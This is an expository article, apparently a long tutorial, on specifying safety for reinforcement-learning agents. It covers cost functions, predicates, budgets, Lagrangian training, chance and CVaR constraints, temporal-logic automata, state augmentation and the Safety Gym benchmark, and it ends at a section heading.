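# Cost functions and predicates as safety specifications for learned agents

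## Costs, predicates and budgets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward describes the task but often leaves out the damage an agent might do along the way, so designers who worry about that damage need to specify it separately. A common choice is a cost, which is a number the training process records when the agent does something unsafe, with a limit on the total.

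At each step the agent is in a state s (for a robot, its position and sensor readings, for example) and takes an action a. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a reward r. The policy π is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) defines it as a map from each state to a probability for every available action, so a policy can choose partly at random. A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many formulations multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Later rewards then count for less, unless γ = 1.

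### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that most authors credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost function c and a limit d:

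maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, c(sₜ, aₜ) is the per-step cost, and d is the budget. The sum of the per-step costs over one trajectory is the episode cost. The second line, the expected-cost constraint, requires the average episode cost to stay within the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) uses this form for robots that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements.

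Achiam and colleagues motivate their work with an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product. While learning, it might damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. In a CMDP, the reward covers the assembly and the costs cover this harm.

Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy may exceed the cost limit in one episode and make up for it in another. Some stricter versions limit the cost at every step, which is the subject of *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023). Others limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

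### From predicates to costs

A cost function needs a rule for when to charge. The simplest rule is a predicate, a true-or-false test on behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, a project that trains a simulated household robot, define two kinds. A state-action predicate φ tests one state and the action taken in it:

φ(s, a) = 1 if and only if Pₛ(s) and Pₐ(a) and R(s, a)

Pₛ is a condition on the state, Pₐ is a condition on the action, and R is the relation between them that creates the risk. The value 1 means unsafe. For a delivery robot in a hospital, Pₛ might be that a wet tile is within reach, Pₐ that the robot drives off, and R that the tile is in its direction of travel.

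A trajectory-level predicate ψ depends on several steps. It is true if certain events happen at times t₀, …, tₖ in the trajectory and stand in a specified temporal relation. Suppose the robot may cross a wet patch but must dry its wheels on a mat before entering a ward. Crossing the patch and entering the ward are each allowed, but doing them in that order without using the mat in between is a violation. A test on a single step cannot detect this violation unless the state records that the wheels are wet.

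φ converts directly into an indicator cost, with the training process assigning a cost of 1 at each step where the predicate is true and 0 at every other step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the same construction with a set of unsafe states, where each step inside the set costs 1. For ψ, Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 at the final step of the stretch that breaks the rule. The mistake, such as driving past the mat, may have happened many steps earlier, and the learning algorithm has to identify which action caused the violation. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

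Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), who worked on video game characters, point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that with indicator costs, the average episode cost divided by the number of steps is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs (a weighted share if there is a discount). A budget of 5 in a 500-step episode therefore allows violations on 1% of steps, and a designer can turn "stay out of the lava 99% of the time" directly into a budget. Reversing a rule is also easy, since "look at the marker" becomes a cost of 1 for every step spent not looking.

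A dense cost also changes before a violation, so the agent gets a signal while it still has time to turn. For the delivery robot, the cost could be max(0, 1 − x), where x is the distance in metres to the nearest wet tile. This is zero beyond a metre and rises steadily to 1 at the water's edge. However, the episode cost no longer counts violations, since ten steps at half a metre from the water cost as much as five steps in it. This makes sensible budgets hard to guess. Roy and colleagues cite earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was normal.

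### Why designers keep safety out of the reward

A simpler option is to subtract the cost from the reward and train on r − w·c with a fixed weight w. This needs no budget and works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the Safety Gym test environments, argues against this approach and proposes constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements.

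They mainly object that nobody can compute the right w from the safety requirement before training. If w is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed weight also doesn't keep the agent within its limits during training, which matters if training happens in the real world. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks that point, whereas with a fixed penalty the agent keeps giving up task performance to reduce cost below it.

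They also appeal to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They conjecture, but did not test, that costs can be reused across tasks more easily than rewards. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot builds, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little help with the next.

There is experimental evidence that the weight is hard to find. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker rule alone, many weights worked. With the marker and lava rules together, 2 of 49 training runs produced an agent that followed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 runs did.

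### A robot, a wet floor and three routes

An invented example shows the effect of the weight w. The delivery robot earns 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. Each step on the wet floor has an indicator cost of 1, and there is no discount. The robot can take the shortcut through the wet patch (10 steps, 4 of them wet), skirt the edge (12 steps, 2 wet), or detour through a dry corridor (16 steps). The columns on the right give return minus w times episode cost.

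| Route | Return | Episode cost | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 | w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 4 | **8** | 4 | 0 |
| Edge | 8 | 2 | 7 | **5** | 3 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Below w = 1 the robot takes the shortcut, between 1 and 2 it skirts the edge, and above 2 it makes the detour. A designer who can tolerate two wet steps per delivery wants the edge route, and can specify it directly with a budget of 2. With a penalty, the designer has to find a weight between 1 and 2. If deliveries become urgent and each step subtracts 2 from the reward instead of 1, that range shifts to between 2 and 4. The old weight of 1.5 then makes the robot take the shortcut through the water, while the budget of 2 needs no change.

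Sometimes no weight makes the edge route the best choice. If furniture along the edge makes that route take 14 steps and return 6, then at w = 1.5 the shortcut and the detour both score 4 and the edge route scores 3. The shortcut wins at lower weights and the detour wins at higher ones. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a textbook problem, which is to minimise cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is where sin(x) equals ε. Every penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which makes sin(x) lower than the limit requires.

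The furnished corridor also shows why, as Roy and colleagues note, the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. With a budget of 2, the robot does better than the edge route if it tosses a coin before each delivery to choose between the shortcut and the detour. Its average cost is then exactly 2 and its average return is 7 instead of 6. This is also a reason for some unease about averages, since half the deliveries now go through the deepest part of the water.

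### The Lagrangian method

Most of the systems trained under a budget still use a penalty in the end, but they let training find the weight. The method starts from a combined objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d )

J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected episode cost, and λ ≥ 0 the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that moves. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ moves to make it as small as possible. If the policy overspends, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L. If it underspends, a smaller λ does. In practice the loop goes like this:

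1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average episode cost.
2. Update the multiplier: λ becomes max(0, λ + η · (average episode cost − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using r − λ·c as the reward.
4. Repeat.

The third step works because, if reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal is the value of the reward plus the weighted value of the cost. Wachi and colleagues give this additivity as a reason the expected-cost constraint is popular.

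With the original three routes, suppose the budget is 2, λ starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the robot always finds the best route for the current λ. It first takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget by 2, so λ rises to 0.6. The shortcut is still best, so λ rises again to 1.2. The edge route is now best and its cost equals the budget, so λ stays at 1.2. This value lies in the band from 1 to 2, which nobody had to know in advance.

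If the budget is 1 instead, no single route costs exactly that much. After a few rounds, λ moves back and forth between 1.8, where the robot skirts the edge and exceeds the budget, and 2.1, where it makes the detour and uses less than the budget allows. The average cost is right, but whichever policy the designer saves at the end is either too risky or too cautious. This oscillation is a known weakness of plain Lagrangian training. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, concede that it does not settle even on their cosine problem without a damped update of the multiplier. *ShieldVLA* (2026) calls Lagrangian training the main current approach for robots that act on images and instructions, and describes leftover violations and over-caution as frequent results.

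A budget that no policy can meet is worse, because the multiplier can grow until learning collapses. This happened when Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and they had to rescale the multipliers to keep them bounded. They also found that an agent given five achievable rules at once kept them all but never did its task until they added success at the task as a further constraint.

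A fixed penalty is still not the better default for a real requirement. In a small classification test with a target of 70%, Ramirez and colleagues hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier, but with none of the same 20 numbers used as penalty weights. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. Their stronger argument is that a stated budget improves accountability, because outsiders can check it and loosening it is visible, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They recommend penalties for mere preferences and warn that a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

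### What a budget cannot settle

These methods all take the cost function as given. Ray and colleagues report the objection that errors in the cost function can still produce unsafe agents, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that designers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that separating what to do from what not to do should make the learning easier. This is a reason to prefer constraints, but it doesn't show that any particular cost function is the right one.

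In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) formalize the gap as the cost design problem. A cost function trains the policy, and a fitness score measures how well the trained policy does what its designers wanted. The designers can compute this score only by running the policy. A policy can stay within its budget and still score badly. The task is to find a cost function whose trained policy scores highest.

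Three questions help identify the gap in any system, whether a simulated robot or a language model that calls tools: what does the cost measure, what does the trained policy avoid as a result, and which hazards does the cost leave out? The delivery robot's cost counts steps on wet tiles, so the policy learns to limit those steps. The cost doesn't cover the water the robot carries into the ward on its wheels, or the patient who has to step aside for it in the dry corridor.

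## How limits on single steps relate to limits on whole trajectories

A designer can limit the average cost per episode, the chance of any violation, the cost of each episode, the cost of the worst episodes, or the cost of every step. Under the same cost function, a policy can meet one of these limits and fail all the others.

### Five limits on the same cost

Let C = Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) be the episode cost of one run, without a discount for now. If c is an indicator cost, C is a count of violations, written N below. Both numbers vary from run to run, because chance affects the environment and often the policy too. With P for probability, the five limits are:

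- Expected episode cost: E[C] ≤ d
- Probability of any violation: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ
- Budget on every run: P(C ≤ d) = 1
- Conditional value at risk: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(C) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes
- Per-step constraint: P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w at every step t) = 1

Control engineers call the second a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. The third and fifth hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) motivates the third with aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough. For the fifth, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass. The robot may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, whatever happened earlier in the run, and one mistake is irreversible.

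Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, distinguish the five with a small example. A policy has an episode cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. They set the budget at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. Suppose the cost is an indicator cost and the designer would accept a 1% risk of any violation.

| Limit | This policy | Allowed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
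| Expected episode cost | 10 | 25 | yes |
| Probability of any violation | 10% | 1% | no |
| Cost of every run | up to 100 | 25 | no |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 100 | 25 | no |
| Cost of every step | up to 1 | 0 | no |

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, including the first, second, third and fifth of these but not CVaR. They say formulation A transforms into formulation B if, for every version of A, some version of B allows exactly the same policies. If B allows only some of those policies, it is a conservative approximation of A, which is safe to use in A's place but stricter than necessary.

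### A budget of zero

The simplest conversion is between a budget and a per-step constraint. Suppose that step costs are never negative and that the budget requires E[C] ≤ 0, where C is the sum of the step costs in an episode. Since C is never negative, its expectation can be zero only if C is zero with probability one, and C is zero only if every step has zero cost. The budget is therefore met exactly when, with probability one, every step has zero cost.

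*FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) rewrites a per-step limit as a CMDP. It assigns a cost of 1 to each step where the original cost leaves its permitted range, and sets the budget for the whole trajectory to zero. A budget above zero can't be converted back into fixed limits on each step. For example, if a video game character can survive a certain number of hits over the whole game, no fixed division of those hits among individual moments gives the same rule.

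The equivalence fails if costs can be negative. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of −1 to each step the delivery robot spends on a drying mat, to encourage clean wheels. The robot can then drive through the puddle for four steps, stand on the mat for four steps and finish with an episode cost of zero. It can do this on every run and still meet the zero budget. Costs can also cancel across runs, if the episode cost is +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half.

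A zero budget also causes a problem in Lagrangian training. Because costs are non-negative, their total can never be below zero, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. If the agent cannot avoid some violations, λ grows without limit.

### From expected counts to probabilities

For an indicator cost, the expected count and the probability of any violation bound each other. In a run with at least one violation, N is at least 1 and at most the number of steps T. In a run without violations, N is 0. Averaging over runs gives

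P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ T · P(N ≥ 1)

Wachi and colleagues derive the left half from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

A budget of 25 violations per episode on average therefore doesn't limit the probability of a violation, since the bound it gives is 25 and no probability exceeds 1. A policy with exactly 25 violations in every episode meets the budget. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% through this bound, the designer needs a budget of 0.01, or an average of one violation per hundred episodes.

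If the risk of any violation in a 1,000-step episode is limited to 1%, the expected number of violations per episode can still be as high as 10, because the one episode in a hundred that goes wrong may have a violation at every step. A policy that makes ten violations in every episode has the same expected number, but its risk is 100%.

The budget of 0.01 is a conservative approximation, and it is more conservative when violations come in clusters. If a robot that enters the water typically spends 50 steps there, an expected count of 0.01 means that it enters the water in only about 0.02% of episodes. The designer asked for a limit of 1%, so the policy is fifty times more cautious than required and probably has a lower return.

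*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the risk limit for a whole episode, δ, into the cost of each state. In an episode with T + 1 states, an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), and a safe one is deliberately given a negative cost of −δ/(T + 1). For a 1% risk limit and 1,000 states, these costs are 0.99999 and −0.00001. The episode's total cost is N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe states, so a budget of zero limits the expected number of unsafe states to δ rather than requiring no violations at all. The paper notes that this condition is sufficient for the probability limit but not equivalent to it.

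Designers can also start with a looser requirement on the share of steps that are safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that meeting this cumulative form of a chance constraint is necessary but not sufficient for safety, though a suitably tightened limit preserves the safety guarantee up to a chosen time horizon. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for optimising the probability of safety directly, and derives bounds under which this gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than the cumulative form.

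Some guarantees contain a different kind of probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy it runs during learning keeps its expected cost within budget. That probability concerns chance in the learning process, and single runs may still exceed the budget. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) ask the designer to specify what share of runs must be free of violations and how confident to be that the policy reaches that share. They start by treating all possible shares as equally plausible and update this belief after each test run. By their formula, 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are free of violations requires 298 consecutive test runs without a violation.

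### The worst tenth of episodes

CVaR takes the severity of bad episodes into account as well as their frequency. Its exact definition is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. To estimate it for α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming run 100 episodes, sort them by cost and average the ten most expensive. In their example those ten cost 100 each, so the CVaR is 100, while the mean is 10. With α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the highest possible cost. Some authors, including Sootla and colleagues, label it from the other end, so that their level of 0.9 is the worst tenth.

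For non-negative costs, a budget on the mean also limits the CVaR. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes α · CVaR_α(C) to the mean and the other episodes contribute at least zero, so CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α. The example reaches this bound, since 100 = 10/0.1. A designer who can only constrain the mean but wants the worst tenth of episodes to average at most 25 would need a budget of 2.5.

Ordinary Lagrangian training does not directly control the tail of the cost distribution. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the multiplier's update depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same update even if their costs are distributed very differently. On standard navigation tasks, they measured costs of several times the budget in the worst tenth of trajectories.

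A CVaR limit doesn't cap the cost of each episode. If nine of the ten worst episodes cost 20 each and the other costs 70, their average is 25, so the policy meets a CVaR limit of 25 computed over those ten episodes.

### The effect of discounting

The discussion so far assumed that a violation counts the same whenever it happens, but many algorithms discount costs as they discount rewards. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has weight 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so about 150 violations around that step count as much as one at the start.

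Under a discounted budget of 25 with γ = 0.99, a policy could avoid violations for the first 138 steps of a 1,000-step episode and then commit one at each of the remaining 862. Its discounted cost would be just under 25 and its undiscounted cost 862. One can read this discount factor as a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step. The budget makes sense on that reading because few episodes would get that far, but it makes less sense for a robot that runs for all 1,000 steps.

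Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train their cost estimates on discounted sums but are evaluated on undiscounted sums. The same mismatch affects methods that train on an estimated CVaR. Raising γ reduces the mismatch, since at 0.999 a violation at step 500 still has a weight of about 0.61, but estimates of future cost then tend to be noisier.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, discounting can push the probability of a violation above the limit δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). Giving safe states a smaller credit corrects for this by making the constraint more conservative. With a zero budget and non-negative costs, discounting doesn't change which policies pass, because every step keeps a positive weight. But discounted late violations barely change the measured average, so training puts little pressure on the policy to avoid them.

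### Rules that need memory

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the delivery robot must not step on the carpet after stepping in the puddle. Like the earlier rule about the drying mat, this is a trajectory-level predicate, so a test on a single step cannot detect a violation.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind. It combines tests on single states, such as "on the carpet", with operators that refer to time. For a finite trajectory, the three main operators mean:

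- □φ, "always φ": φ is true in every state.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ is true in at least one state.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ is true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it.

The carpet rule is □(puddle → □¬carpet), where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Whenever the robot is in the puddle, it must stay off the carpet from then on.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), defines safety properties for the plans of language-model agents in the same logic. One example is that authentication must come before data access, which can be written as (¬access U login) ∨ □¬access. The second part is needed because "until" requires the login to happen eventually, so an agent that never logs in or accesses the data would violate the first part alone.

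Belzner and Wirsing write ℙ≥p(□φ) for the requirement that φ holds throughout the episode with probability at least p. This means the probability of any violation is at most δ = 1 − p. If φ is a test on single states, they assign a positive cost to each state that fails it, so an episode satisfies □φ exactly when its cost is zero.

For the carpet rule, the state first needs a memory. A finite automaton supplies one. It is a small machine with a fixed list of memory values and a table of how each event changes them. The robot starts with "dry":

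| Memory | Enters puddle | Enters carpet | Enters other floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | wet, cost 0 | dry, cost 0 | dry, cost 0 |
| wet | wet, cost 0 | broken, cost 1 | wet, cost 0 |
| broken | broken, cost 0 | broken, cost 0 | broken, cost 0 |

If the state is expanded to the pair (s, q), where q is the memory value, the rule becomes an ordinary indicator cost on state and action, and every method for per-step costs applies. The policy must also receive q as an input. Otherwise, it must treat the tile beside the carpet the same way whether the wheels are wet or dry. If a drying mat should allow the robot to use the carpet again, the table needs one more column, in which "wet" changes to "dry".

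Because of the "broken" value, this automaton assigns a cost at most once per episode, so N is either 0 or 1 and its average is exactly the probability of a violation. A budget of 0.01 is therefore exactly a 1% limit on that probability. The same method works for any indicator cost if one bit of memory is added to record whether a violation has already happened, and only the first violation is assigned a cost. The undiscounted expected-cost constraint then matches the probability limit exactly instead of approximating it.

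Penalizing only the first violation leaves the robot free to drive over the carpet for the rest of the day. It also gives the learner less information than a count would, which is why Belzner and Wirsing add up the violations.

Every temporal-logic formula over finite trajectories has an automaton like this, although the number of memory values can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Another difficulty is that rules with "eventually" can delay the penalty. If the robot must eventually return to its charging dock, we can't tell that it has failed until the episode ends, so the penalty comes at the last step.

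Temporal logic also has a graded reading, called robustness, which measures how comfortably a trajectory satisfies a formula. It starts from a number for each basic test, positive if the test is true and negative if it is false. For "keep at least 0.2 metres from the carpet", the number is the distance minus 0.2. The operators then combine the numbers:

- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger.
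- "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- For φ U ψ, each step t gets the lower of two numbers, the value of ψ at t and the lowest value of φ before t. The result is the highest of these over all t.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.2 metres from the carpet. If it passes at distances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, its margins are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The robustness of "always" is the smallest margin, 0.1, so the robot obeyed the rule with 10 centimetres to spare. Like a dense cost, robustness gives the learner a warning before a violation. But because it is a minimum over time and not a sum, a brief violation and a long one of the same depth get the same score. Turning robustness into a per-step signal requires remembering the lowest margin so far, which is closely related to methods that limit the worst step of a trajectory.

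### The remaining budget as part of the state

A budget on every run can use memory in the same way. If the robot may take at most two wet steps per delivery, the automaton needs the values 2, 1, 0 and "overspent". *Sauté RL* generalises this countdown to costs of any non-negative size. (The name is short for "safety augmented".) Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state and update it at every step:

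z₀ = d,  zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

The agent receives its normal reward while z ≥ 0. Once z is negative, every step brings a large penalty instead. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no separate constraint and one extra number in its state.

This works because costs are non-negative, so a run that exceeds the budget can never get back under it. Keeping the total within d is therefore the same as keeping z at or above zero at every step. With negative costs, a run could exceed the budget and then recover, so the two requirements would differ.

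Suppose the robot is on the edge route, which normally has two wet steps, and it skids on the first one and uses up its whole budget of 2. With z = 0, it has to leave the edge and take the dry corridor. A policy without z could not respond to the skid, because its state on that tile would look the same whether or not the robot had skidded. The method also rules out choosing between the shortcut and the detour at random with equal probability. That policy met the budget on average, but the shortcut has four wet steps, so half the runs would exceed the limit.

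Dividing by γ makes unused budget grow. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 grows to about 100 if the robot incurs no cost for 138 steps. The robot can then incur a cost of 1 at every step forever, because (100 − 1)/0.99 = 100.

Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to prove their main conversions. If costs are non-negative, an episode's total cost stays within budget exactly when the cost of each step is no larger than the budget remaining at that step. A budget on every run is therefore a per-step constraint whose limit varies over time, and they prove a similar result for averages. They conclude that per-step constraints are more general than cumulative ones, whereas Sun and colleagues claim that cumulative constraints are more general.

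The two claims are compatible because they refer to different per-step limits. Sun and colleagues mean limits fixed in advance, like a speed limit. Wachi and colleagues allow a limit that depends on the cost the robot has already accumulated or, in the version for averages, on the policy itself, so a designer can't write it down before the run. The conversion is exact, but it moves the budget into the state and doesn't simplify it.

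Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity and boundedness conditions, the best policy for the new problem needs only s and z, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it. Because the budget is the starting value of z, one trained policy can work for several budgets. The main weakness is that training needs a finite penalty, so a large enough reward could still make exceeding the budget worthwhile. Only an infinite penalty rules this out in every case. Sootla and colleagues also prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows.

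In later work, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the penalty with a bounded term that depends on how the balance changes. The paper can then bound both the lost reward and the total violation during learning, but the goal is no longer a guarantee on every run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) keeps the cost so far in the state and extends the idea to handle limits on the mean, the probability of overspending and the CVaR in one framework.

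McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the requirement that the accumulated cost never exceed the budget. They confirm that policies based on the current state alone are no longer sufficient, and that the best policy can be deterministic if it also uses the accumulated cost. They also show that computing even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. This is plausible because deciding where to spend a fixed budget resembles the knapsack problem. If the costs are not too large, their method efficiently finds a policy that earns the optimal return and exceeds the budget by as little as the designer likes.

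### Constraints that no single reward can express

In the furnished corridor, no penalty weight made the edge route the delivery robot's best choice. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate treat a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if ranking the policies by expected return gives the same order.

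Their first theorem concerns rankings of policies built from several objectives, such as return and episode cost. If any single Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the original objectives does too. A constraint ranks policies that break the limit by how close they come to meeting it, and ranks those that meet it by return alone. No weighted sum produces this ranking, so no Markov reward can express it, except in trivial cases where the two objectives already rank policies identically, every policy meets the limit, or no policy does better than just reaching it.

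The theorem assumes that the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. A designer who already knew that the edge route was right could therefore write a reward for it. They reply that training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. That is a fair point about practice, but the theorem still shows less than "rewards cannot express constraints" might suggest. The theorem also keeps the state fixed. *Sauté RL* avoids the result by enlarging the state and enforcing a limit on every run instead of on the average.

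*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about the optimum. An agent moves between a base and two rooms. From the base it must go to one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The agent can solve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available moves, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

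Now replace the two requirements with rewards. The agent earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in the first room and λ₂ in the second:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can and spends half its time there, so at least one room gets too little.
- If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that room forever.
- If the higher weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the less valuable room.
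- If both weights are 1, every place is worth the same, and every policy is optimal.

The last case includes the right policy along with all the wrong ones. It also gives the correct optimal value, as the theory of Lagrange multipliers for CMDPs predicts. A designer who knows the right multipliers can therefore learn from them how good the best policy is, but not which policy it is.

Whenever a CMDP needs a random policy, as in the furnished corridor, several policies are tied at the correct Lagrange multiplier, and Lagrangian training tends to switch between them. Using smaller update steps does not remove the tie.

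Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep switching on purpose. They train a policy that takes the multipliers as part of its state, and continue to update them after deployment. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. When the shortfall in one room grows, its multiplier rises and the agent goes there. They prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and that the return is close to optimal. In a simulation with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met their targets.

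For safety, the guarantee has two gaps. It covers only long-run averages, so a bad stretch is acceptable if a good one makes up for it. The proof also assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, which is impossible when the budget is zero and costs can't be negative.

Per-step rewards are also limited in expressing risk aversion. A designer might want an episode with a cost of 100 to count for more than ten episodes with a cost of 10 each. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically and γ is at least 0.5, then the return under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return under the other. Under these conditions, no per-step reward can preserve the ranking while making large totals count disproportionately. Such a reward may exist for a particular environment, where many trajectories are impossible, but building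 it takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and it may fail in another.

The last class of rules Skalse and Abate consider is about what an agent could do, rather than what it does. "Always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to avoid places from which it can't return, but not to actually go back. For any one environment, a designer can list those places and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a rule in all environments, unless the rule depends on the environment only in trivial ways. The feasible set, which contains the states from which some policy can still avoid every future violation, also depends on what an agent could do, as do many proposals for limiting side effects. Skalse and Abate also suggest that a robot trained in an imperfect simulator may be safer if it learns to avoid states from which it could quickly get into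 danger, because the simulator may underestimate how often that happens.

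## A binary cost for entering hazards: Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, made the indicator cost standard in tests of safe learning methods. In the simplest task, a robot drives from goal to goal around a flat arena and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a dangerous circle on the floor. Researchers still use these tasks and their successors, partly because an unconstrained learner does well at them by driving straight through the circles.

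### The tasks and what they charge

Safety Gym has three robots. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can be given any of three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions (Goal), pressing whichever of several buttons lights up (Button), or pushing a box to a series of positions (Push). The robot is rewarded for progress towards the current goal and gets a bonus for reaching it.

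Every combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot memorise one safe route.

Five kinds of element can carry a cost:

| Element | Description | A step costs 1 if the robot … |
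|---|---|---|
| Hazard | circle on the floor, no physical barrier | is inside it |
| Vase | small fragile object | touches or moves it |
| Pillar | large fixed obstacle | touches it |
| Button | a button other than the current goal | presses it |
| Gremlin | moving object | touches it |

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merge these into a single indicator cost. The cost is 1 on any step with at least one unsafe interaction, so a collision with a gremlin counts the same as a step in a hazard. The budget is an average undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps. They treat the budget as the system designer's choice, but later benchmarks have mostly kept 25.

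The robot can hit some objects in the arena without incurring a cost. PointGoal1 contains one such vase, so a policy can follow the specification perfectly and still break it. Level 1 of the Push task contains one such pillar. The cost also does not depend on how hard the robot hits something.

### The results of 2019

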